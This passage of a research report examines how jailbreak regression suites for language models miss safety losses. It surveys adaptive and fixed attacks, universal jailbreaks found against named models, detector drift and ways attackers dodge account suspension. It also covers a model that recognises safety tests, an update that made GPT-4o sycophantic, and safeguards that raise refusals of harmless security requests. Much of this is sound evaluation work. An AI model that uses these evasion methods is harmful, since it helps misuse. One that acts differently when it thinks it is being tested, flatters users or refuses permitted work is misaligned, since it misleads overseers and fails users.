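| Qwen3-1.7B, ACT to BCT | 2.4% → 51.0% | 14% → 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, ACT to BCT | 11.2% → 14.3% | 33% → 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning, ACT to BCT | 1.0% → 0.0% | 0% → 15.3% |
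| gpt-oss-20b, ACT to BCT | 4.5% → 0.0% | 1% → 1% |

The trained attacker found a clear loss of resistance in six of the eight switches. The fixed attacks clearly revealed only two of those six, for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B in the ACT study. They showed no difference for Qwen3-4B, and for Phi-4 they made the weaker model look slightly better. The four failures for Qwen3-8B in the OPCT study are too few for McNemar's test to detect a difference.

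The figures for OPCT and BCT come from the results tables of Han and colleagues. Their main text gives lower rates for BCT under the trained attacker, 12% instead of 16.9% and 4% instead of 12.0%. If the lower rates are correct, the evidence of a loss for Qwen3-8B largely disappears, but the fixed test would still have missed the loss for Qwen3-4B.

The number of attempts may account for much of the gap. The fixed prompts were all role-play and scenario jailbreaks, and the trained attacker began with examples of the same kind. If each attempt had an independent 0.46% chance of success, 40 attempts per goal would break about 16.9% of goals, while about 100 prompts tried once each would produce fewer than one failure on average. The attacker could have reached its result for Qwen3-4B through repeated attempts alone. The experiment doesn't show whether repetition or better attacks produced the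 result, but the fixed test missed the difference in either case.

A zero can also be misleading when the model has stopped working properly. After BCT, gpt-oss-20b resisted every attack in both of Han and colleagues' tests, but its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8%. The judge doesn't count vague or useless answers as successful attacks, so the model may have looked safe partly because it could no longer answer much. After OPCT, the mathematics score was 88.4%.

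The trained attacker did not always succeed more often than the fixed attacks. Against Qwen3-1.7B after BCT, it succeeded 36% of the time, while the fixed attacks succeeded 51% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the two may have been equally effective, but it would be wrong to assume that an adaptive attack always works at least as well as a fixed one.

### Why more prompts cannot fill a gap in coverage

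When a suite contains no attacks from a technique family, adding more prompts of the kinds it already has will not reveal a regression in that family. Let w be the share of the suite's prompts that belong to a given family and Δp the change in that family's success rate after the update. The expected change in the suite's overall success rate is the sum over all families:

Change in suite = Σ (w × Δp)

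If the suite has no prompts from a family, its w is zero, and the product is zero however large Δp is. Expanding the suite from 500 prompts to 50,000 measures the other families more precisely but still doesn't measure this one. A very small share is nearly as bad, because a family with five prompts can never produce the six flips that McNemar's test needs, even if every prompt starts to work.

Success rates vary enough between techniques that the choice of attacks can change the result. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 documented attacks on ten models under the same conditions. Against GPT-5.1, the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but six never worked, and two related ones succeeded 94% and 90% of the time. A suite of only those six failed attacks would have given the model a perfect score. One of the six was TAP, the tree search that AI4I also used, so a team could have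 included an adaptive search and still found nothing.

*Jailbreak Foundry* tested each model once, so it shows how badly a team could misjudge a model's safety at one point in time. A team could also miss a change in safety. If a model used to resist the 94% attack and no longer does, every result could stay the same unless the team runs that attack or a similar one.

If an update makes a model less willing to refuse in general, attacks of every kind should work better, so a regression in one family should show up in the others. But some losses are much narrower, such as GPT-4's loss of resistance to GPTFuzz in April 2024, and tests of other families could miss them.

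### What 500 refusals in a row prove

Suppose the new version refuses all 500 prompts in a suite. Its true failure rate need not be zero, because a model that fails rarely can get through 500 prompts by luck. If each prompt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^500. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

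p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

The rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides three by the number of trials, also gives 0.6% for 500 prompts. This is a modest assurance, because if the true rate were 0.6%, an attacker who tried 500 fresh prompts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

The bound also covers only prompts like those in the sample. Strictly, the team would have to draw its 500 prompts at random from all the prompts it cares about, which is impossible if those include attacks that no one has invented. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B after BCT, no fixed attack worked, and they give a 95% interval of 0% to 3.8% for the success rate. The trained attacker, which had 40 attempts, then broke 16.9% of goals. The interval was correct, but it applied only to single role-play prompts like the ones they had sampled.

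AI4I provides a more extreme example. It made 46,956 attempts on Fable 5 with six fixed templates and confirmed 17 successes, or 0.04%. The margin of error on a sample that large is tiny, yet tree search broke the same model on 5.02% of goals. More attempts with the same templates would not have brought the team's estimate closer to that figure.

Many suites also contain fewer independent tests than their size suggests. If the 500 prompts come from wrapping 25 harmful requests in 20 templates, the team has tried only 20 templates. If it had drawn those templates at random from a large pool and none worked, the same calculation with 20 in place of 500 shows that up to 14% of the pool could still work. With eight technique families in place of 20 templates, the limit is 31%. Real suites are not random samples of templates or families, so these limits are illustrations, but they show that many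 similar prompts add little.

The judge's errors also affect the result. If the judge misses 16.4% of harmful replies, as the MLCommons judge did on human-labelled examples, 500 apparent passes put an upper limit of about 0.7% on the true failure rate, rather than 0.6%. The correction is small if the judge misses replies at random, but it could be much larger if the judge consistently misses one style of harmful answer that the new version tends to produce.

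Two perfect scores on a regression test are only limited evidence that the new version is as safe as the old one. If both versions refuse all 500 prompts, each version's true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.6%, so the new version could be many times easier to break than the old one.

### A change that OpenAI's tests did not cover

An OpenAI update from April 2025 shows how a company can miss a change in its model's behaviour. On 24 and 25 April, the company released a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This didn't involve jailbreaks or users trying to get round a safeguard. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and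 began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

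Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard test questions and tried the model on a small number of users. The test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, so adding more questions of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

Some expert testers who chatted freely with the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block future releases on the basis of qualitative warnings, even when the numbers look good.

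The case supports open-ended testing, because people working without a script noticed a change that the fixed tests did not detect. But it doesn't show that a fixed test could not have detected it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but it left sycophancy out of its release tests. Other researchers had already published a way to measure it by asking the same question with and without a user's stated opinion, which Han and colleagues later used. Running a fixed set of such questions on both versions could well have caught the regression.

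### Do adaptive tests exaggerate the danger?

A developer might reply that few companies will ever face the kind of attacker that adaptive tests simulate. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort that takes. In some of their tests, the attacker can also see how confident a filter is in each decision, which ordinary customers usually can't see. Most real misuse may come from people who copy a prompt from the internet and give up when it fails. Fixed suites measure that risk fairly well, and Nasr and colleagues accept that even imperfect filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

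Many of these tests also omit the protections around a model. For example, Google DeepMind runs small classifiers called probes on Gemini's internal state to look for signs that a user is planning a cyberattack. A provider can also watch an account over time and suspend it after repeated suspicious requests. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts is then much easier to spot than one who needs a single prompt.

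A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to suspension with probability d. The chance of success before suspension is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If p is 1% and d is 5%, this comes to about 17%. Without monitoring, an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed eventually. An adaptive test that ignores suspension could therefore greatly overstate what one account can achieve.

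However, attackers can open more than one account. With five accounts under the same assumptions, the chance of at least one success is about 60%. Attackers can also practise on an open-weight model, where nobody is watching, or use a universal jailbreak that an expert has already found. Filters have limits too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and suggests combining probes with measures aimed at users rather than single prompts. Cisco's Amy Chang similarly says in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it.

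Successful attacks do not always need a large budget. AI4I found that its adaptive attacks usually succeeded within one or two rounds of revision, and its persuasion attack used a single prompt. Testers in the study by Li and colleagues took an average of between 13 and 17 minutes per successful attack. AI4I also completed nearly 67,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 through a hosted gateway. Account monitoring evidently did not stop that campaign, although a gateway that serves many customers may hide which customer sent each request.

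The developer's reply is strongest against claims about the level of risk, since a 95% success rate in a laboratory does not mean that 95% of real attackers will succeed. It is a weaker reason to ignore regressions, because monitoring reduces their effect but does not eliminate it. If an update raises the success rate per attempt from 1% to 3% and the monitoring stays the same, an attacker's chance of success before suspension rises from 17% to 38% with one account, and from 60% to 91% with five. An update could also weaken the monitoring along with the model, because a probe reads the internal states of one particular model and the update may change those states.

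## How well do old attacks stand in for new ones?

Results from a known-attack suite could predict how a model responds to attacks that nobody has written yet if most new jailbreaks recombine old techniques. For example, an attacker might translate a familiar role-play into Zulu, combining two known techniques in a new prompt. If attackers mostly work this way, a team that tests every known technique will learn much of what a search for new attacks would reveal.

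This argument assumes that new attacks consist of old techniques, and that a model that resists those techniques separately also resists them in combination. Either assumption could be wrong. Tests by Chu and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second, because encoding a request almost never worked against Llama 3.1 until they combined it with instructions on how to answer.

The first step can also become true by definition. If "hiding the request in a story" counts as a technique, almost any attack that uses a story is an old one, however differently models respond to it. To test the hypothesis properly, someone has to fix the list of techniques first and then check whether a model's results on them predict its results on later attacks. For a regression test, the two sets of results also have to change together, so that an update that makes new attacks easier makes old ones easier too.

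### Blocking variants of an attack

Some evidence for the hypothesis comes from work on defences. Peng, Michael and colleagues (*Rapid Response*, 2024) tested how well a filter could block a type of jailbreak after its developers had seen one successful example. They used six strategies, including ciphers and conversations that move gradually towards a forbidden topic. For each strategy, a language model imitated the example to write 1,000 similar attacks with other harmful goals. They then trained a filter on these attacks and on harmless queries, and placed it in front of three models, including GPT-4o.

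On average, the filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of altered versions by 93.6%. For example, the filter learned from messages in a Caesar cipher or ASCII code and was then tested on messages in Morse code.

Some of the altered attacks recombined techniques from the training attacks. One training strategy misspelled sensitive words, inserted random characters and translated parts of the request. The altered version of another strategy, PAIR, added the same three changes, so the filter's training had covered PAIR and these changes separately but not together. The averages don't show how well the filter did on that combination alone.

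Every altered attack used a strategy that the filter had already seen, although Peng and colleagues call these attacks "out-of-distribution". The result therefore supports generalisation within a technique, not to a new one. The filter was still less effective against the altered attacks, which kept about 6.4% of their original success, compared with 0.4% for the unaltered ones. A simpler defence that searched for patterns in the text also worked well on unaltered attacks, but lost much more of its effect on the altered ones.

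The experiment also concerns training rather than testing. It shows that a filter trained to block one attack often blocks its close relatives. A model that becomes weak to one attack might likewise become weak to its relatives, but the researchers did not test this.

### Attacks that carry over between models

If models share weaknesses, an attack found on one can reveal a problem in another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open-weight models, ten times each.

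They also measured how alike the models were. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation of each one, the list of numbers that the model computes from the text. Within each model, they paired each prompt with the 100 others whose representations were closest. The similarity of two models is the number of pairs found in both, divided by the number found in either.

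The researchers then checked whether a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was never poor between highly similar models, but it was only sometimes good between dissimilar ones. The link was closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. They also trained some models to imitate others' answers to harmless requests, which made the models more similar. Jailbreaks written for the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated.

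Successive versions of a model are often similar, so a jailbreak that works well on the old version is a good candidate for the new one. But this kind of prediction finds weaknesses that both versions share, not regressions. The study also follows the same attack from one model to another, so it does not show that a model that resists one attack will resist a different one.

Angell and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, as well as gaps in their safety training. If several techniques exploit the same flaw, testing a model with an old attack could reveal a weakness to a new one. Shared flaws would support the recombination hypothesis, but the researchers would need to compare the flaws behind different techniques to establish that they are shared.

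### FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations

The search behind FAR.AI's security leaderboard tests recombined techniques on a large scale (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It started with 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online communities. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as a technical document with a missing chapter for the model to complete. Another 21 strengthen an attack, for example by giving the model a persona or falsely claiming authority. The rest are 17 ways of disguising the content and six scripted follow-up messages.

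An attack contains one core strategy, any number of the 21 additions, at most one disguise and at most one follow-up. If all the blocks were compatible, there would be about six billion combinations (23 × 2^21 × 18 × 7). FAR.AI puts the number of valid ones at more than 100 million. A suite can therefore include every technique and still cover only a tiny fraction of the valid combinations.

The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester designed another 500. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so none changed in response to a model's answers. The team first tried each attack on eight harmful goals in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If an attack succeeded on at least half of a domain's goals, the team tried it on 24 new goals, and if it passed the same threshold again, on the full set of 72. An attack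 counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

| Universal jailbreaks found | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| From 500 expert-guided combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |

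The expert's combinations were far more likely than random ones to be universal jailbreaks. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Yet both sets of attacks exposed the same weak areas. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

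This is encouraging for a team without expert testers, because random combinations showed where an expert would do best. But both sets used the same components, so the correlation doesn't show that either set would predict the success of an attack built from different ones.

The counts are probably too low. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 replies and found that it missed 23.6% of successful attacks and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those error rates held in the main test, an attack that scored 75% would have succeeded on about 98% of goals. The rates may differ there, because the researchers balanced 400 of the 600 replies between ones the judge had marked as successes and failures. Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros, because human reviewers read 200 replies from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and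 confirmed no successful attacks.

Still, many attacks could work even if none in the sample did. By the rule of three, no success in 1,000 random combinations means that up to 0.3% of all combinations could be universal jailbreaks, or 300,000 in a pool of 100 million.

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, so counting them could not show whether the newer versions had become safer or less safe. AI4I found a difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 by counting individual goals. A developer with a well-defended model needs to record partial successes too.

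### One domain improved and four did not

FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.3, an older version than Grok 4.5. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the newer version had a similar number or more. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 overall.

A team that tested only biological requests would have reported a clear improvement. Perhaps the developer had strengthened a filter for biological content, which would not help against requests about explosives. Resistance to a set of techniques in one domain did not predict resistance to the same techniques in another. The recombination hypothesis concerns only attack techniques, so a suite also has to cover the different subjects of harmful requests.

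Grok 4.5 may have improved less than the fall from ten to zero suggests. An attack would drop out of the count if it succeeded on 54 of the 72 goals against Grok 4.3 and 53 against Grok 4.5. The ten attacks may also have shared components, in which case they are not ten independent signs of progress.

### What AISI found in GPT-5.6 Sol

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a very different result for GPT-5.6 Sol than FAR.AI did. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks that involved finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbreaks also didn't appear to make the model less capable on public tests of offensive hacking. This is OpenAI's account of AISI's work, but the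 company had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product.

The two tests differed in several ways.

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful domains | Five, including cyber | Universal jailbreaks reported in cyber |
| Tasks | Requests in a chat, some with a scripted follow-up | Included long tasks with the model working as an agent |
| Access | The public programming interface | Also the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier labels |
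| Effort | 1,500 attacks fixed in advance | Several rounds, with successful attacks often taking hours to develop |
| Timing | Week of 13 July 2026 | Before the July launch, with fixes between rounds |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | Some in every round |

AISI's testers had more access than an ordinary attacker, which could explain much of the difference between the two tests. They could see which safeguard had stopped a request and why, while an ordinary attacker sees only that the request failed. AISI's testers also attacked earlier configurations of the safeguards. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, and FAR.AI ran its tests after the launch. The choice of domain doesn't explain the difference, because both tests covered cyber requests.

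The fixes probably did not remove the underlying weakness, because AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. The same contrast had appeared earlier with GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for that model, on which FAR.AI found none. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

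These results make it unsafe to infer from 1,500 failed combinations that a well-informed expert would also fail, but they do not refute the recombination hypothesis. AISI's testers may have used familiar techniques and relied on the extra feedback to find one of the rare combinations that worked, or they may have found a technique missing from FAR.AI's list. To find out which, someone with access to the jailbreaks would have to identify the techniques in them and check how many FAR.AI had included.

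OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one let an attacker get past all the safeguards and solve 10.0% of the tasks on a cyber benchmark. After OpenAI added protections, an attacker using the same jailbreak solved none. This confirms that OpenAI had blocked that jailbreak, but a team would need to test other attacks to learn how far the protection extended.

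### How quickly detectors lose track of new jailbreaks

If new jailbreaks resemble old ones, a detector trained on old ones should keep working. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

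The increase is large in relative terms, but the detector still caught more than nine jailbreaks in ten. Retraining it every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This could work only because most new jailbreaks were similar enough to earlier ones for the detector to label them correctly. The result is good evidence that jailbreaks written by people in 2023 changed gradually.

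However, the way the researchers chose their data makes that conclusion easier to reach. They drew many of the jailbreaks from a public website, choosing popular ones more often, so the same one could appear again months later. The detector may have missed a larger share of the jailbreaks that were really new. The study also covered only single messages and assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

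Retraining did not work for completely new types of attack. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that replaces the harmful request in a suspicious prompt with other harmful requests. If the model answers those too, the surrounding text is probably a jailbreak. This method missed more attacks overall, but it found some that the retrained detector had missed, including jailbreaks with endings generated by software.

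Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, asked more directly whether a new attack looks like any known one. They define a source as one attack method applied to one model. For each incoming prompt, their monitor compares the model's internal representation with those from every known source. It then calculates p_k, roughly the share of stored prompts from source k that are at least as unusual for that source as the new prompt. A low p_k means that source k is a poor match. The monitor combines the results for the last ten prompts:

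Evidence of a new source = the minimum over k of the average of −log p_k

Because we take the minimum, the evidence is strong only if even the best-matching source fits badly. The Persist-3 monitor raises an alarm when the evidence stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. It flagged 45.8% of unseen sources as new, while a second monitor that uses the whole history of the stream flagged 64.8%.

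Many of the unseen sources were therefore measurably different from everything in the collection, which counts against a strong version of the recombination hypothesis. The rest may have resembled known attacks, or the monitors may have missed the difference. An unfamiliar representation also doesn't mean that an attack will succeed. But the method could help a team check whether the attacks from a new search are unlike those already in its suite.

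### Harmful requests in unfamiliar literary styles

A model can reliably refuse harmful requests and still fail when the requests are written in an unusual style. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful requests from an MLCommons benchmark in five styles, including a cyberpunk story, a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Each prompt then asked for an analysis of the text that would bring out the hidden instructions. The researchers sent each prompt as a single message and did not revise it after a refusal.

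Across 31 models, the original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55% of the time. The theological version succeeded most often, at 64.68%, and the memoir least often, at 36.83%. Success rates were high for both serious harms, such as chemical and biological weapons, and milder ones, such as advice about elections.

Success rates on the original requests were also a poor guide to how developers would compare on the rewritten ones. Anthropic's models had the lowest success rate for rewritten requests, at 16.73%, followed by MiniMax's, at 29.24%. Subtracting the published increases gives original rates of roughly 3% for Anthropic and 0.3% for MiniMax, so MiniMax's models had looked safer on the original requests.

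This comparison is between plain requests and disguised ones, not between old jailbreaks and new ones. It shows that a suite without jailbreaks is inadequate, but a suite with role-play and other fictional attacks might have predicted the failures. Galisai and colleagues trace the new attacks to two known weaknesses: models respond less safely to unfamiliar forms of text, and a demanding task can make them less likely to follow their safety rules. The styles of the attacks are new, though, and the 28-point gap between the best and worst of them shows that style matters.

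### What follows for the three kinds of known attack

Results from frozen prompts generalise least. Shen and colleagues found that typing errors alone can make old jailbreaks work much more often. FAR.AI adapts public prompts instead of copying them because it expects developers to have blocked the exact wording. A model that refuses a frozen prompt may therefore have learned only to recognise that prompt. A failure to refuse is more informative, since an attacker can use the same prompt immediately and close variants may work too.

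Re-applied techniques generalise further, especially when a team combines them and tries them in every harmful domain. The evidence that old attacks can stand in for new ones is fairly good for new wordings and close variants, although the experiment by Peng and colleagues used older models and tested a filter. The evidence is mixed for new combinations. On two weak models, FAR.AI's random attacks predicted where its expert would succeed, but FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol did not predict AISI's results. There is little reason to rely on old techniques to stand in for ones that nobody has documented.

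A technique family covers the most attacks in principle, but a team can test it only by trying particular techniques. If a model resists three kinds of encoding, the team has learned about those three and perhaps some closely related ones, but not about encoding in general. Family labels help a team find gaps in a suite, but they do not show that its results apply to very different attacks.

There is even less evidence about regressions, because most of these studies measured each model or filter at one point in time. FAR.AI's comparison of Grok 4.3 and 4.5 is an exception, but it used the same kinds of attack on both versions, so it could not show whether resistance to old and new techniques changes together. If re-applied techniques start to work more often after an update, the team should expect that some new attacks have become easier too. New attacks may also have become easier when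 re-applied techniques work no more often than before.

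## Why does a known-attack suite lose value over time?

A known-attack suite becomes less informative as it ages, even if its prompts stay the same. Later versions of the model may refuse nearly every prompt in it. The developer may have trained them on those prompts, or they may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. They may also detect that they are being tested. Each problem distorts comparisons between versions differently and needs its own remedy.

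### When the model refuses nearly everything

A suite is saturated when the model refuses almost every prompt in it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how close some test sets are to that point. Muse Spark, the language model behind the Meta AI assistant, was tested with the assistant's safeguards in place. It refused 98.0% of prompts in a biology test, 99.4% in one on chemical agents, 99.6% in one on severe cyber misuse and 99.9% in one on social engineering. A later model could improve on the last score by at most 0.1 percentage points. Yet these high refusal rates still left room for successful attacks. When another model attacked Muse Spark over several messages, adapting to its replies, it succeeded 44.6% of the time. That test covered other kinds of request and left out the assistant's safeguards, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

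A saturated suite can still detect regressions but not improvements. Suppose the old version fails 4 of 500 prompts. Even if the new version fixes all four and breaks nothing, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.125, so no new version can do significantly better. But a new version could start to fail any of the other 496 prompts, and if it failed ten of them and fixed none of the original four, the p-value would be 0.002.

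This asymmetry is the main argument for keeping old tests. A public leaderboard ranks models, so it has little use once they all score about the same. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, for example, ranked models by how many harmful replies they gave to 1,000 prompts written by ten full-time testers, and the company retired it in January 2025. A developer with a copy of those prompts could still run them before every release. If a new version failed 50 prompts that its predecessor had refused, that would be a regression.

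However, a saturated suite detects mainly large regressions, because its attacks are so weak that they rarely succeed against the model. The table shows what would happen if an update tripled every attack's odds of success.

| Success rate before the update | Success rate after | Expected failures in 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.05 → 0.15 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 5 → 15 |
| 10% | 25% | 50 → 125 |

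A suite containing only attacks from the top row would almost certainly show no change. A team should therefore keep the old prompts, add harder ones, and report the two groups separately. If it pools them, thousands of easy refusals can make a serious change among the harder prompts look tiny.

### Training on the test

When a model fails a stored prompt, the simplest fix is to add that prompt to the training data with a refusal as the correct answer. The next version will probably pass the test, but it may still fail if an attacker rewords the prompt. Test material can also enter the training data by accident, because developers train on text from the web and many jailbreaks are public. Researchers call both cases contamination.

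There is little direct evidence of contamination in safety tests. Scale AI acknowledges that the three models its testers had practised on most, Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, may have been trained on past attacks, which could have strengthened their defences, but it did not measure the effect. There is a more concrete example from tests of ability. When Meta ran a benchmark built from machine-learning competitions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to recall winning solutions in some of their attempts. Nothing suggests that published jailbreaks are less likely to be in training data than published solutions.

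McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, assessed how well 26 benchmarks guard against problems of this kind. They listed 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users and gave each a severity between 0 and 1. Each starts with a likelihood of 1, and a benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce either number:

Points = (severity × likelihood before precautions) − (severity × likelihood after precautions)

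A developer that can run a benchmark as often as it likes can tune a model to it. The researchers gave this problem a severity of 0.8. They estimated that refusing to run tests on demand cuts the problem's likelihood by 70%, which earns 0.8 − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.56 points. They added up the points for each of five qualities, including longevity, and scaled each total to a range of 0 to 100.

Most benchmarks scored poorly on longevity. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, scored 75, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52. No other benchmark scored above 28. The public version of ARC-AGI scored only 9, which shows how heavily the method weights secrecy. A collection of red-team attacks published by Anthropic scored 5. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mostly to the goals of academic researchers, who are encouraged to publish their data so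 that others can repeat their work.

The longevity score measures precautions, not how quickly a benchmark lost value. McGregor and colleagues checked whether benchmarks with higher scores had lasted longer, but they had only seven to compare and drew no conclusion. The scores depend on expert judgement, and five reviewers who scored the same benchmark separately agreed only moderately. At least one of the researchers helped to create AILuminate. The basic case for secrecy still holds, because a developer can't train on prompts it has never seen. But an outside tester has to send its prompts to the developer's servers to test a hosted model, so even a private suite becomes less private with use.

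A developer's own team has the opposite problem, because it works closely with the people who train the model. It can divide the suite in two, give one half to the people who fix weaknesses and reserve the other for release tests. Suppose the model has 40 failures on each half before a round of fixes. If it then has 2 on the shared half and 35 on the reserved half, the training has taught it to refuse particular prompts and done little about the underlying weakness. The team should divide the suite by attack template, because a random split would put most templates in both halves, and training on the shared half would then improve results on the reserved half too.

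Contamination can also exaggerate a regression. If the developer drops the extra training examples from a later version, the stored prompts may start working again, even though the model's resistance to other wordings hasn't changed. The regression is real, because anyone who copies the old prompts will benefit, but it is narrower than you would infer from the number of negative flips.

Software testers call a version of this problem the pesticide paradox. Boris Beizer observed in his textbook *Software Testing Techniques* that every method of finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs it can't find, much as a pesticide leaves behind the insects it can't kill. Programmers fix the bugs their tests reveal, so the same tests find fewer new bugs over time. Programmers still keep the old tests because a later change can bring an old bug back. The parallel is imperfect because fixing a program usually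 corrects the fault for every input that triggers it, while training a model on one prompt may correct little beyond that prompt.

### Refusing the look of an attack

A model can also learn to refuse messages that resemble known jailbreaks, regardless of what the messages ask for. For example, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused to answer even "1 + 1" when it was placed inside old jailbreaks. After that update, 39 of 55 jailbreaks from the main online communities succeeded less than 10% of the time. The researchers who had collected them suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard.

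Something similar may explain why three of the five larger systems in the MLCommons benchmark, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies to disguised requests than to plain ones. The three smallest systems had an average Resilience Gap of about 21 points. If the overall gap of 7.57 gives each system equal weight, the five larger ones averaged slightly below zero. Maple and colleagues list recognised attacks, misunderstood requests, errors by the judge, genuine robustness and the settings used to generate replies as possible causes. They warn that a developer could train a model to reject any prompt that looks like a jailbreak, even a benign one, and that a system that does nothing is only trivially safe.

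A team can separate most of these explanations by putting harmless requests in the same disguises.

| Reply to a harmless request in disguise | Likely reason for refusing or failing to answer a harmful one |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | The model understood the disguise and objected to the harm |
| A refusal | The model reacted to the disguise |
| A confused or irrelevant answer | The model did not understand the request |

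If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in a template and 3% of harmless ones, it is responding to the content. If it refuses 95% of the harmless ones instead, it is responding mostly to the template. People still have to read some of the replies to the harmful requests, because this test can't detect the judge's mistakes.

Safeguards can increase refusals considerably without stopping many more attacks. Without the Meta AI safeguards, Muse Spark refused 11.0% of harmless, plainly worded requests about computer security. Adding them raised that share to 17.6% in one mode and 30.3% in another. In a separate cyber misuse test, the safeguards lowered the attack success rate only from 9.0% to 8.2%.

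A defence that reacts to wording also makes later comparisons harder to interpret. If the developer removes it to reduce over-refusal, hundreds of frozen prompts may start to work at the same time. The team should run reworded copies of the same attacks on both versions to learn whether the model has become weaker in general. If the frozen prompts succeed much more often on the new version but the reworded ones do not, the old version's refusals depended mostly on the familiar wording.

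### Recognising the test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than it would with real users. Meta used another language model to search the reasoning that Muse Spark writes before it answers for any sign that it suspected a test. The detailed section of the report says such signs appeared in 17.6% of replies on public evaluations and 1.0% on internal ones. The report's summary gives 19.8% and 2.0%, but the detailed section is probably more reliable because the results listed for the six public evaluations average 17.6%. The rate ranged from about 7% on a test of following conflicting instructions to nearly 36% on DeceptionBench, which asks the model to help deceive someone.

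Meta suggests that Muse Spark's training data may have included discussions of the public tests, or that the internal scenarios may have seemed more realistic. Results from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, give some support to the first explanation. Apollo found the highest rate of test recognition it had seen in any model, and Muse Spark sometimes named Apollo in its reasoning.

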